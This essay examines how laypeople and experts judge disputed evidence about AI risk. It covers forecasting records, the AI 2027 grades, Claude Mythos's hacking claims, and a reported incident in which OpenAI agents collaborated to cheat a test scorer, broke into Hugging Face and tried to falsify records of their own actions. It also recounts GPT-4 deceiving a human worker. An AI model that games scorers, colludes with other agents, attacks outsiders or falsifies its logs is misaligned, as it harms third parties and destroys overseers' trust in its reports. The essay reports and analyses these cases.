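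Whether alarms from the laboratory can overcome Bob's distrust depends on how often he thinks an unreliable laboratory would raise the alarm. If he puts the probability at 0.8, a long enough run of alarms will persuade him to trust it, because a reliable laboratory with bad news would raise the alarm even more often. If he puts it at 0.9 or above, no run of alarms from that laboratory can persuade him, even if every one is true. In that case, Bob will have applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout, and only evidence from another source could show him that he was wrong.

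## Whose judgement and which methods each side trusts

A person who cannot judge a technical dispute herself has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how she can do that rationally when two apparent experts contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. In the AI dispute, each kind of evidence gives both sides some reason to discount the other.

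Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and who can use them to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert need only know the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Hinton and LeCun are both experts on AI risk in the weaker sense. If either is badly wrong about the risk, he is not an expert in the stronger sense, but onlookers cannot yet tell which of them, if either, is wrong.

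### Arguments, numbers and credentials

A layperson usually can't check the technical premises of an argument, but she can watch how the two experts respond to each other's points. If one rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman takes this as a fallible sign that the first knows more. He adds that quick, polished replies are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too.

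Both sides could apply this test to Gowers's unpublished conversation with Yudkowsky. A concerned expert could cite Gowers as a sceptic who had not yet done the reading. A sceptic could reply that Yudkowsky has defended the same thesis for about twenty years, and that anyone with that much practice will have an answer to every objection, whether or not the objection is sound.

Counting experts is harder than it looks. Suppose that an expert, X, would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Her endorsement doubles the odds on the claim. When another expert, Y, agrees with her, Goldman's analysis multiplies the odds by a further factor:

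P(Y agrees, given that X does and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X does and the claim is false)

If Y formed his view separately and is as reliable as X, this factor is also 2. If he follows X nine times out of ten whether she is right or wrong, the factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and his agreement adds nothing, nor would the agreement of a thousand more followers like him. Y's agreement still counts when he has considered X's view if he examined her reasons, looked for objections she had missed, and would have dissented if he had found a good one.

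Each side can therefore dismiss the other's numbers as repeated opinion rather than independent judgement. A sceptic may suspect that many worried researchers took their views from the same few books and published survey medians, while a concerned expert may suspect that many unworried researchers adopted their colleagues' confidence. Nobody has measured how independent either group's opinions are. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects to counting experts at all, arguing that they share the same cognitive biases, but that objection applies to sceptical experts too.

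The people who answer surveys have also selected themselves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people who made forecasts for AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. About 73% said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The median answer to a similar question in the AI Impacts survey was 10%, so at most half of those respondents gave a higher figure.

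Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who think AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, suspect that AI research and forecasting tend to attract people who worry about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. The results of the 2022 tournament don't fit their suspicion about forecasters well, since the superforecasters gave much lower risk estimates than the AI specialists did.

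Goldman counts credentials as a form of agreement too, because an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts it considers fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other machine-learning researchers approve of its holder's work, but no institution can certify anyone's judgement about human extinction in the same way.

Building AI seems to make people better judges of part of the question. Someone who trains models knows a lot about how they fail and how fast they are improving. But the danger also depends on what companies, governments and criminals do with the models, and a person who designs car engines may know little about why people drive drunk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a forecast of AI's next five years in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls his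 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says that his predictions about its social effects mostly went in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

### Money, careers and reputation

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Even so, knowing who paid for a report would have helped a reader predict its conclusion.

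AI companies have financial reasons both to warn and to reassure. Large companies may gain from strict safety rules if the rules burden small competitors more. An employee who holds shares in his company and calls for a halt to its main product speaks against his financial interest. He deserves somewhat more trust for that, though he may also gain standing among colleagues who share his fears.

Safety nonprofits depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and their researchers have built careers on it. Goldman warns that a research community may habitually exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in the AI safety community, a high estimate of the risk has become a way to show commitment to the cause. But one philanthropic fund concerned about AI, the Future Fund, held a contest that invited challenges to its views. Bates entered it with *‘Dissolving’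 AI Risk*, which estimated the risk at only 1.6%.

Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun runs an AI company that strict regulation might hamper. Narayanan and Kapoor say their first essay on AI as a normal technology quickly became the most influential thing either had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book on the same theme. They would now lose something by changing their minds, as would Kokotajlo, who founded an organisation to publish AI forecasts.

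In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should think when all the experts may be biased, or when she does not know which of them are. A layperson following the AI risk debate is in roughly that position. She can use the experts' interests to identify which claims need checking, but those interests give her little reason to prefer one side as a whole.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

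Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. If the same people keep getting such questions right, a novice can infer that they have special knowledge without having it herself.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a test of this kind. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in the various risks, two groups with rival claims to knowledge about the future, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* puts it. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI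 went on to achieve:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
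| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one big surprise, which the experts had thought two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Treating the results as independent would exaggerate the difference, making the experts' combined probability for all four about 65 times the superforecasters'.

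The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. So it is hard to tell whether the AI experts had real insight into their field or only the enthusiasm that specialists tend to have for their own technology.

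Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

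The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. The test is weak, however, because 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, give only a noisy measure of a person's skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

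Forecasts for 2025 alone show a similar pattern. AI Digest's respondents accurately predicted AI's results on most tests of its abilities. For example, their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to call computers or technology the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. According to Epoch AI, respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

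### How *AI 2027* has fared

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They have since graded it twice. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and judged that most qualitative predictions were on pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% or 84%, but the graders preferred 65% because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

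Grading the scenario's forecasts leaves a lot of room for judgement. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The graders put the best actual score at 74.5%, a rise of about a fifth of the predicted gain, and called progress "surprisingly slow". *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the same forecast remarkably close, because another model reached 82% by the end of September. The two assessments also give different scores for Claude Opus 4.1, 74.5% and 80% respectively.

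The graders also looked at the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with the original model's central projection, and 0.66 times when compared with the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench prediction that had missed, and some predictions about computing power, so the higher estimate does not show that progress had sped up. They said their biggest error was their prediction about public concern about AI. They also conceded that the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, although the scenario said it would do so by mid-2026.

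The authors gave these grades to their own work, on measures they chose, and they have an interest in a good result. But they wrote the predictions down in advance and have reported their failures. Narayanan and Kapoor offer less to grade. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that benchmark scores and revenue are graded rigorously, while claims about whether AI systems are aligned are almost untestable until something goes badly wrong. Those alignment claims are the most alarming part of *AI 2027*.

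### What a short record shows about 2100

The early results are evidence about how fast AI is improving, which is only one step in the argument that it could cause a catastrophe. They count against a sceptic whose low estimate of the risk depended on AI staying weak, but give little reason for revision to one who expects powerful AI and thinks people will keep control of it. Likewise, a concerned expert who was right about mathematics scores may be wrong about what goals a superintelligent system would have.

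Before the tournament began, the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, was also one of the tournament's organisers.

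Scoring forecasters also does little to detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. The forecasters judge different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so he can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G under the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

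Those numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough under the logarithmic rule, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Even a thousand is far more than any tournament on AI has resolved.

But the thought experiment is about telling tiny risks from slightly larger ones, and many AI experts disagree by much more than that. Suppose one forecaster gave each of twelve similar disasters a 25% chance, another gave each a 1% chance, and none happened. The record would strongly favour the lower estimate, because the higher one implies only a 3% chance of such a run. However, nobody can assemble twelve events that resemble human extinction from AI.

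### Theory and trends, or base rates and observed harm

Concerned experts often argue in several steps that companies will build AI more capable than people, that it will pursue its own goals, that those goals will conflict with human interests, and that people will be unable to stop it. The case for this kind of reasoning is that no such systems have ever existed, so they can be studied only through theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal makes the related point that a count of deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a minute risk of extinction, but would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

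Long arguments are vulnerable because their conclusions depend heavily on numbers nobody can check. If six steps must all hold and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 53% chance. That falls to 26% if each step has an 80% chance, and to 1.6% if each has a 50% chance. A sceptic will say that an author can get any answer they like from such an argument. A concerned expert can reply that disaster could come by several routes, so it could still happen if one step fails.

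Bates models the risk with conditional probabilities and warns that when the uncertainty in them spans several orders of magnitude, "means are misleading". A few very dangerous scenarios can pull the average well above the risk in most of the scenarios the model allows. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

Concerned experts also extrapolate trends, and the tournament provides some support for doing so, since the trend rule did better than individual participants. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use this method to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They estimate the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now doubles programmers'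 speed, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives at a twentyfold speed-up. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

This result depends on whose measurement one trusts. METR found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's own staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times. If the other two estimates stay the same, the Automated Coder is about 33 months away using METR's upper figure and about 13 months away using Anthropic's. People who disagree about whether to trust companies' accounts of their own productivity could therefore run the same extrapolation and get dates more than a year and a half apart.

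An extrapolation can also follow the wrong trend. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed an influential forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the February grading. Cotra predicted the growth of spending and hardware fairly well, but she expected AI algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Her 30% figure came mainly from a single paper about a comparatively easy task. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by less than 4, and 200% growth by 243.

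Sceptics tend to prefer base rates and harms people can already observe. A forecaster who starts from how often something has happened is less likely to be swayed by a vivid story, and the no-change rule's good performance in the tournament supports that caution. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that attention to extinction distracts from the harm AI does now and that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. But the reliability of a base rate depends on its reference class, the set of past events one compares the future with. A habit of expecting little change may help explain why superforecasters gave AI's gold-medal performance only a 2.3% chance.

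### The argument against existential-risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither approach can yield a probability that governments should use, though they do not object to such forecasts in academic research or private decisions. They argue first that, to be legitimate, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A law against publishing powerful AI models, for example, would harm people who benefit from them. One reply is that a government also acts on a view of the risk when it decides not to regulate, and that the people who might die from AI deserve an explanation too.

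Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement. Induction works for car insurance because insurers have records of many similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and fatal accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people could build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that no set of past cases is a perfect match, and that the difference between car insurance and AI extinction is one of degree. A defender of forecasting may conclude that forecasters with a poor comparison should give a wide range of probabilities rather than none.

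Deduction works fairly well for estimating the risk from asteroids. Nobody has recorded the impact of one large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts because the physics is well understood. AI has no comparable theory. Forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those estimates much less reliable than the asteroid ones, and the estimates do not address loss of control at all. A concerned expert can accept this and still think there are good qualitative reasons to take the danger seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that past events can offer qualitative insight, but they object to putting a number on the risk.

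That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to show on the graph. Participants' written reasons contained much speculation and few quantitative models. Forecasters with excellent records could still ask to be trusted without giving reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has a relevant record, for the reasons that F and G illustrate.

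They also suspect that the estimates are too high. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they think it is rational for an unsure forecaster to report the upper end of her range. This is not quite right, because if she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, her best report is the average, 5.05%. That is about 50 times the bottom of her range, but it is her honest probability and not an exaggeration.

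There is also some tension between Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that nobody can estimate the risk and that the estimates are inflated. They could answer that one can detect an upward bias without knowing the true risk. Their main argument applies to low estimates as well as high ones, so if it succeeds, policymakers should set aside the superforecasters' 0.38% along with the AI researchers' 10%.

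*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. According to a summary on the forum where it appeared, forecasts complement scenario planning and show who is consistently right about AI progress. That defence works better for AI progress than for extinction, since nobody would be left to check the forecasts if extinction occurred.

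A more promising reply is that policymakers rarely need an exact figure. A risk modeller who contributed to Marcus's newsletter recommends starting with the decision and asking what probability would change it. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1%. Experts who put the risk at 1% and at 25% should then both support the rule, and their disagreement matters only for more drastic measures. This does not meet the demand for justification, though, because someone still has to explain to the public why the risk is above 0.1%.

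### Why each worldview is hard to see from the other

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* offers an explanation of why exchanges of technical evidence often fail. It describes the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team as one between worldviews, each of which combines assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and tools for investigating it. These parts support one another, so a claim from one worldview can look foolish to someone who reads it through the other.

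The *AI 2027* team faults Narayanan and Kapoor for not providing concrete scenarios for 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor think writing such scenarios makes sense only to people who already share the team's worldview, because the future depends heavily on choices that people and institutions have yet to make. A similar disagreement followed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than trained human teams at forecasting elections. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant biological ability, because they count the use of tools, including AI, as part of human ability.

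The two sides disagree even about which questions are important. Alexander thinks the question of whether AI can improve itself is crucial. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss it, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, in the slow work of turning a model into useful products and getting organisations to change. They therefore say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, which a critic might say protects it from most AI news. People can still check their claim that AI's effects will spread slowly, and the unexpectedly fast growth of AI companies' revenue in 2025 is at least some evidence against it.

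The guide probably overstates how closed the worldviews are to each other. Its authors report eight to ten productive moderated conversations in a year, and they were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. They also say that a person can consistently accept their view of AI's economic effects but not their view of its safety, which would be odd if each worldview had to be accepted or rejected whole. Still, they report that the teams disagree about things anyone can observe now, such as how fast people are adopting AI.

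### The circle

Goldman's layperson has no opinion on the disputed question, but most AI experts do, and they use their opinions to judge one another. Goldman borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's term *direct calibration* for when a scientist rates a colleague by how well the colleague's views match her own. She may then rely on the colleagues she has approved to rate other people. Her list of authorities can grow long this way and still depend entirely on her initial opinions.

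The same thing can happen with methods, because people use a method they trust to choose authorities, who then vouch for that method. Someone who trusts theoretical argument will be impressed by people who have worked through the theory, and they will tell her that base rates are useless for unprecedented events. If she trusts base rates instead, she will be impressed by superforecasters, who usually start from them, and will hear that elaborate theories about the future tend to fail.

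*Evaluating expertise* distinguishes judging experts by their past accuracy, by how they reason, and by what other experts say about them. Only past accuracy seems able to avoid circular reasoning, because anyone can check whether a prediction came true. Both sides already appeal to it. *Introducing AI 2027* cites the success of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast and describes his co-author Eli Lifland as a superforecaster with a first-place ranking. Sceptics cite superforecasters because of their record on geopolitical questions.

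The same circularity appears when people decide which forecasting record matters. A concerned expert will point to the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, on which superforecasters did badly. A sceptic will point to all 38 results, on which the groups did equally well, or to Kokotajlo's mistakes about social effects. Each choice is defensible, but each follows from a prior opinion about whether extinction from AI is mainly a question about technology or society.

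Two opponents could avoid some of this by agreeing on the questions before anyone knows the answers. They would also have to choose questions on which their forecasts differ widely, and many of the available questions do not meet that condition. For example, one tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, which should hardly change anyone's mind about whom to trust.

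## Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Much of the newest evidence about AI risk comes from the companies that build AI, and their critics often cannot examine it because the model is unreleased or the data are internal. This is a problem of *access*. Critics who do see the evidence may disagree with the company about what it shows, which is a problem of *interpretation*. They may also suspect that the company chose what to publish for its own benefit, which is a problem of *interest*. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies, because critics with access to a model can still disagree about what a test result means, and an honest company can still run a misleading test.

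### Access, interpretation and interest

AI companies use new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training results for later models months in advance. As a result, they are often warning about progress that nobody else can see, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Outsiders can compare the warnings only with products already on sale, which may not seem very alarming. When a company says its next model could be catastrophic, outsiders also ask why it is racing to build it.

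Insiders can complain in turn, sometimes fairly, that critics judge systems they have never used. In April 2026, Marcus bet in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, was "probably not as bad as they say", and admitted in the same post that he had not had a chance to use it. But Anthropic had decided who could use Mythos, and a company that withholds a model can't reasonably blame its critics for not having tried it. Using a model also helps with only part of the dispute. An engineer who has worked with Mythos for a month knows better than Marcus what it can do, but she has learned little about how governments would respond to an accident or what goals a much more capable successor would have.

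In 2023, OpenAI told a now well-known story in GPT-4's *system card*, a document in which a company describes a model's training, failures and safety tests. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep bots out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the card did not mention the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. Someone who reads only the card may wrongly think that GPT-4 devised the deception by itself. The fuller account shows that the model could play a part in a deception that people had set up, which is worth knowing but much less frightening.

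Some critics think the warnings themselves serve the industry's interests. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies avoid regulation by flooding public debate with possible future risks, whereas cigarette makers in the 1950s did so by responding to evidence of harm with calls for more research. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts people from environmental damage and exploited workers.

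These critics may be right about the companies' motives. Such motives are a reason to want independent confirmation of a warning, but they do not make it false.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that a large increase in Mythos's capabilities had led the company "to decide not to make it generally available". Its main concern was that Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also announced a cybersecurity consortium, to which it would contribute some of its own money. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes Anthropic's explanation of its decision, then argues that such warnings help keep regulators away.

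Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Anthropic's claims in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Anthropic said Mythos had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that almost all devices use to handle video, in a line of code that security tools had checked millions of times. Mythos was also reportedly the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that would take a human expert days. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, reportedly turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working attacks 1% of the time, and Mythos did so 72% of the time.

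Outsiders can check some of this. FFmpeg's code is public, so once its developers have fixed and published a flaw, anyone with the skill can see that it was real. But the code doesn't show how many false alarms Mythos raised or how much people helped it. A cybersecurity specialist whom Marcus quotes said he did not doubt some of the results, but that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. The comparison between 1% and 72% is even harder to check, because nobody can repeat it without Mythos.

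Marcus soon became more doubtful. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that the testers had switched off a layer of protection that a real attacker would have to defeat. He added that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did "in a simplified preparation", and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. "I feel that we were played," he wrote. The point about downloadable models is weaker than it looks, because the simplification may have removed the hard part, which is finding the flawed passage among millions of lines of code. Spotting a flaw in a short passage is much easier.

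The writer Cal Newport also thought the improvement was incremental. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he says it is hard to tell how much better Mythos is because Anthropic has kept it private, so he relies on published scores from a well-known cybersecurity test, 83.1% for Mythos and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. He calls this solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. But the same scores mean that Mythos failed about half as often as its predecessor, which sounds more impressive, and the Firefox figures suggest a leap on at least one task. So part of the argument about how far Mythos had advanced was about which measure to use.

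The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did have access to the model and ran its own tests in April and May. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that progress on AISI's cyber tasks was ahead of the earlier trend. AISI doesn't sell Mythos, so its results are better evidence than Anthropic's for anyone who suspects the company of exaggerating. But most outsiders could not repeat AISI's tests either, so they had to trust AISI instead of Anthropic. Marcus's objection about easy conditions can also apply to an independent test, since a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one.

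Access was much less of an obstacle in the argument that followed in May. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" METR's graph, and many people on social media panicked.

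Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, accepted METR's data for the sake of argument but disputed what people inferred from them. METR's graph covers only software tasks, and its 50% success threshold is a low bar. The version that requires 80% success looks less alarming, and nobody had data for 95% or 99%. On Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities, Mythos was close to the existing trend. Marcus suspected that much of the recent progress came from adding conventional tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from better underlying models. He also mocked the assumption that the trend would continue, comparing it to predicting that a baby who doubles its weight in four months will weigh a trillion pounds by college.

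Marcus was right that success on half of one set of software tasks does not show that a model can replace a programmer. Customers will not pay for software that fails half the time, but a model that unreliable can still be dangerous, because an attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. The true figure would be lower, because real attempts are not independent: a model that fails once may fail again for the same reason.

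Others doubted METR's method itself. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusions people draw from them. Marcus made a prediction that anyone with access to Mythos could test. He expected it to score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs an AI can do.

Those who took the danger more seriously also drew mixed conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the model was highly aligned by the standards of existing AI. But he agreed with Anthropic that its rare failures could be the most dangerous yet, because people would give it more important work and supervise it less. When Marcus said Mythos was not artificial general intelligence, Mowshowitz replied in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic had never claimed it was, but that the model was "substantially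 closer".

Anthropic's documents also show that a test can miss a danger as well as exaggerate one. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos's alignment before using the model more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. It concludes that companies should rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring models in use. This would make the access problem worse, because outsiders can sometimes get access to a model to test it but cannot easily watch a company's staff use it.

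The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against credulous AI hype* criticises Wiblin for repeating Anthropic's claims with little analysis, and recommends treating a company's documents about a new model as advertising. That is a sensible starting point if readers are as suspicious of Anthropic's claim that Mythos is well aligned as they are of its claims about hacking. But Anthropic had little obvious to gain by admitting that its own review had missed the worst behaviour, so that admission probably deserves more trust than its other claims.

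Marcus was less dismissive overall than "we were played" suggests. He praised Anthropic for showing some restraint in withholding the model, and said that an AI can do serious harm without being generally intelligent. He endorsed a friend's remark that nobody could tell real concern from marketing, and concluded that governments should oversee what companies release. He and many concerned experts could thus support similar rules without agreeing on how dangerous Mythos was.

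### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The first public report of the July attack came from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and no obvious interest in making OpenAI's models look powerful, so a sceptic did not have to take OpenAI's word that the attack had happened.

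The agents' reasons were harder to establish. OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and Redwood Research then carried out a joint review, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

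OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. By their designers' estimate, 30–40% of the exercises were accidentally impossible to complete in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to cooperate. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt's short summary of the review (2026). But they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it, and this search led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the original cheat would have worked.

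Wijk and colleagues inferred what the agents thought from their *chains of thought*, the text that a model writes while it works through a task. Many agents wrote that the attack was wrong or outside their task but joined anyway, apparently because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsifications, all of them small trials as far as the reviewers could tell. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, their aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

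Both sides can use these findings. LeCun, who blamed leaky test environments and poor oversight, could point to the impossible tasks, the failed isolation and the safety filters for hacking, which OpenAI had switched off for the test. He could also note that about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A concerned expert could answer that a poor environment explains how the agents could attack another company, but not why so many did so after recognising that it was off limits. The expert could add that, although people had guided GPT-4 through its deception, nobody designed these exercises to test whether agents would attack an outsider, and the victim was a real company. It is still uncertain how the same models would behave in ordinary work.

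### What the reviewers had to take on trust

The reviewers had much better access than most outsiders get. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI gave them a broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, although most were missing a small part of the agent's activity.

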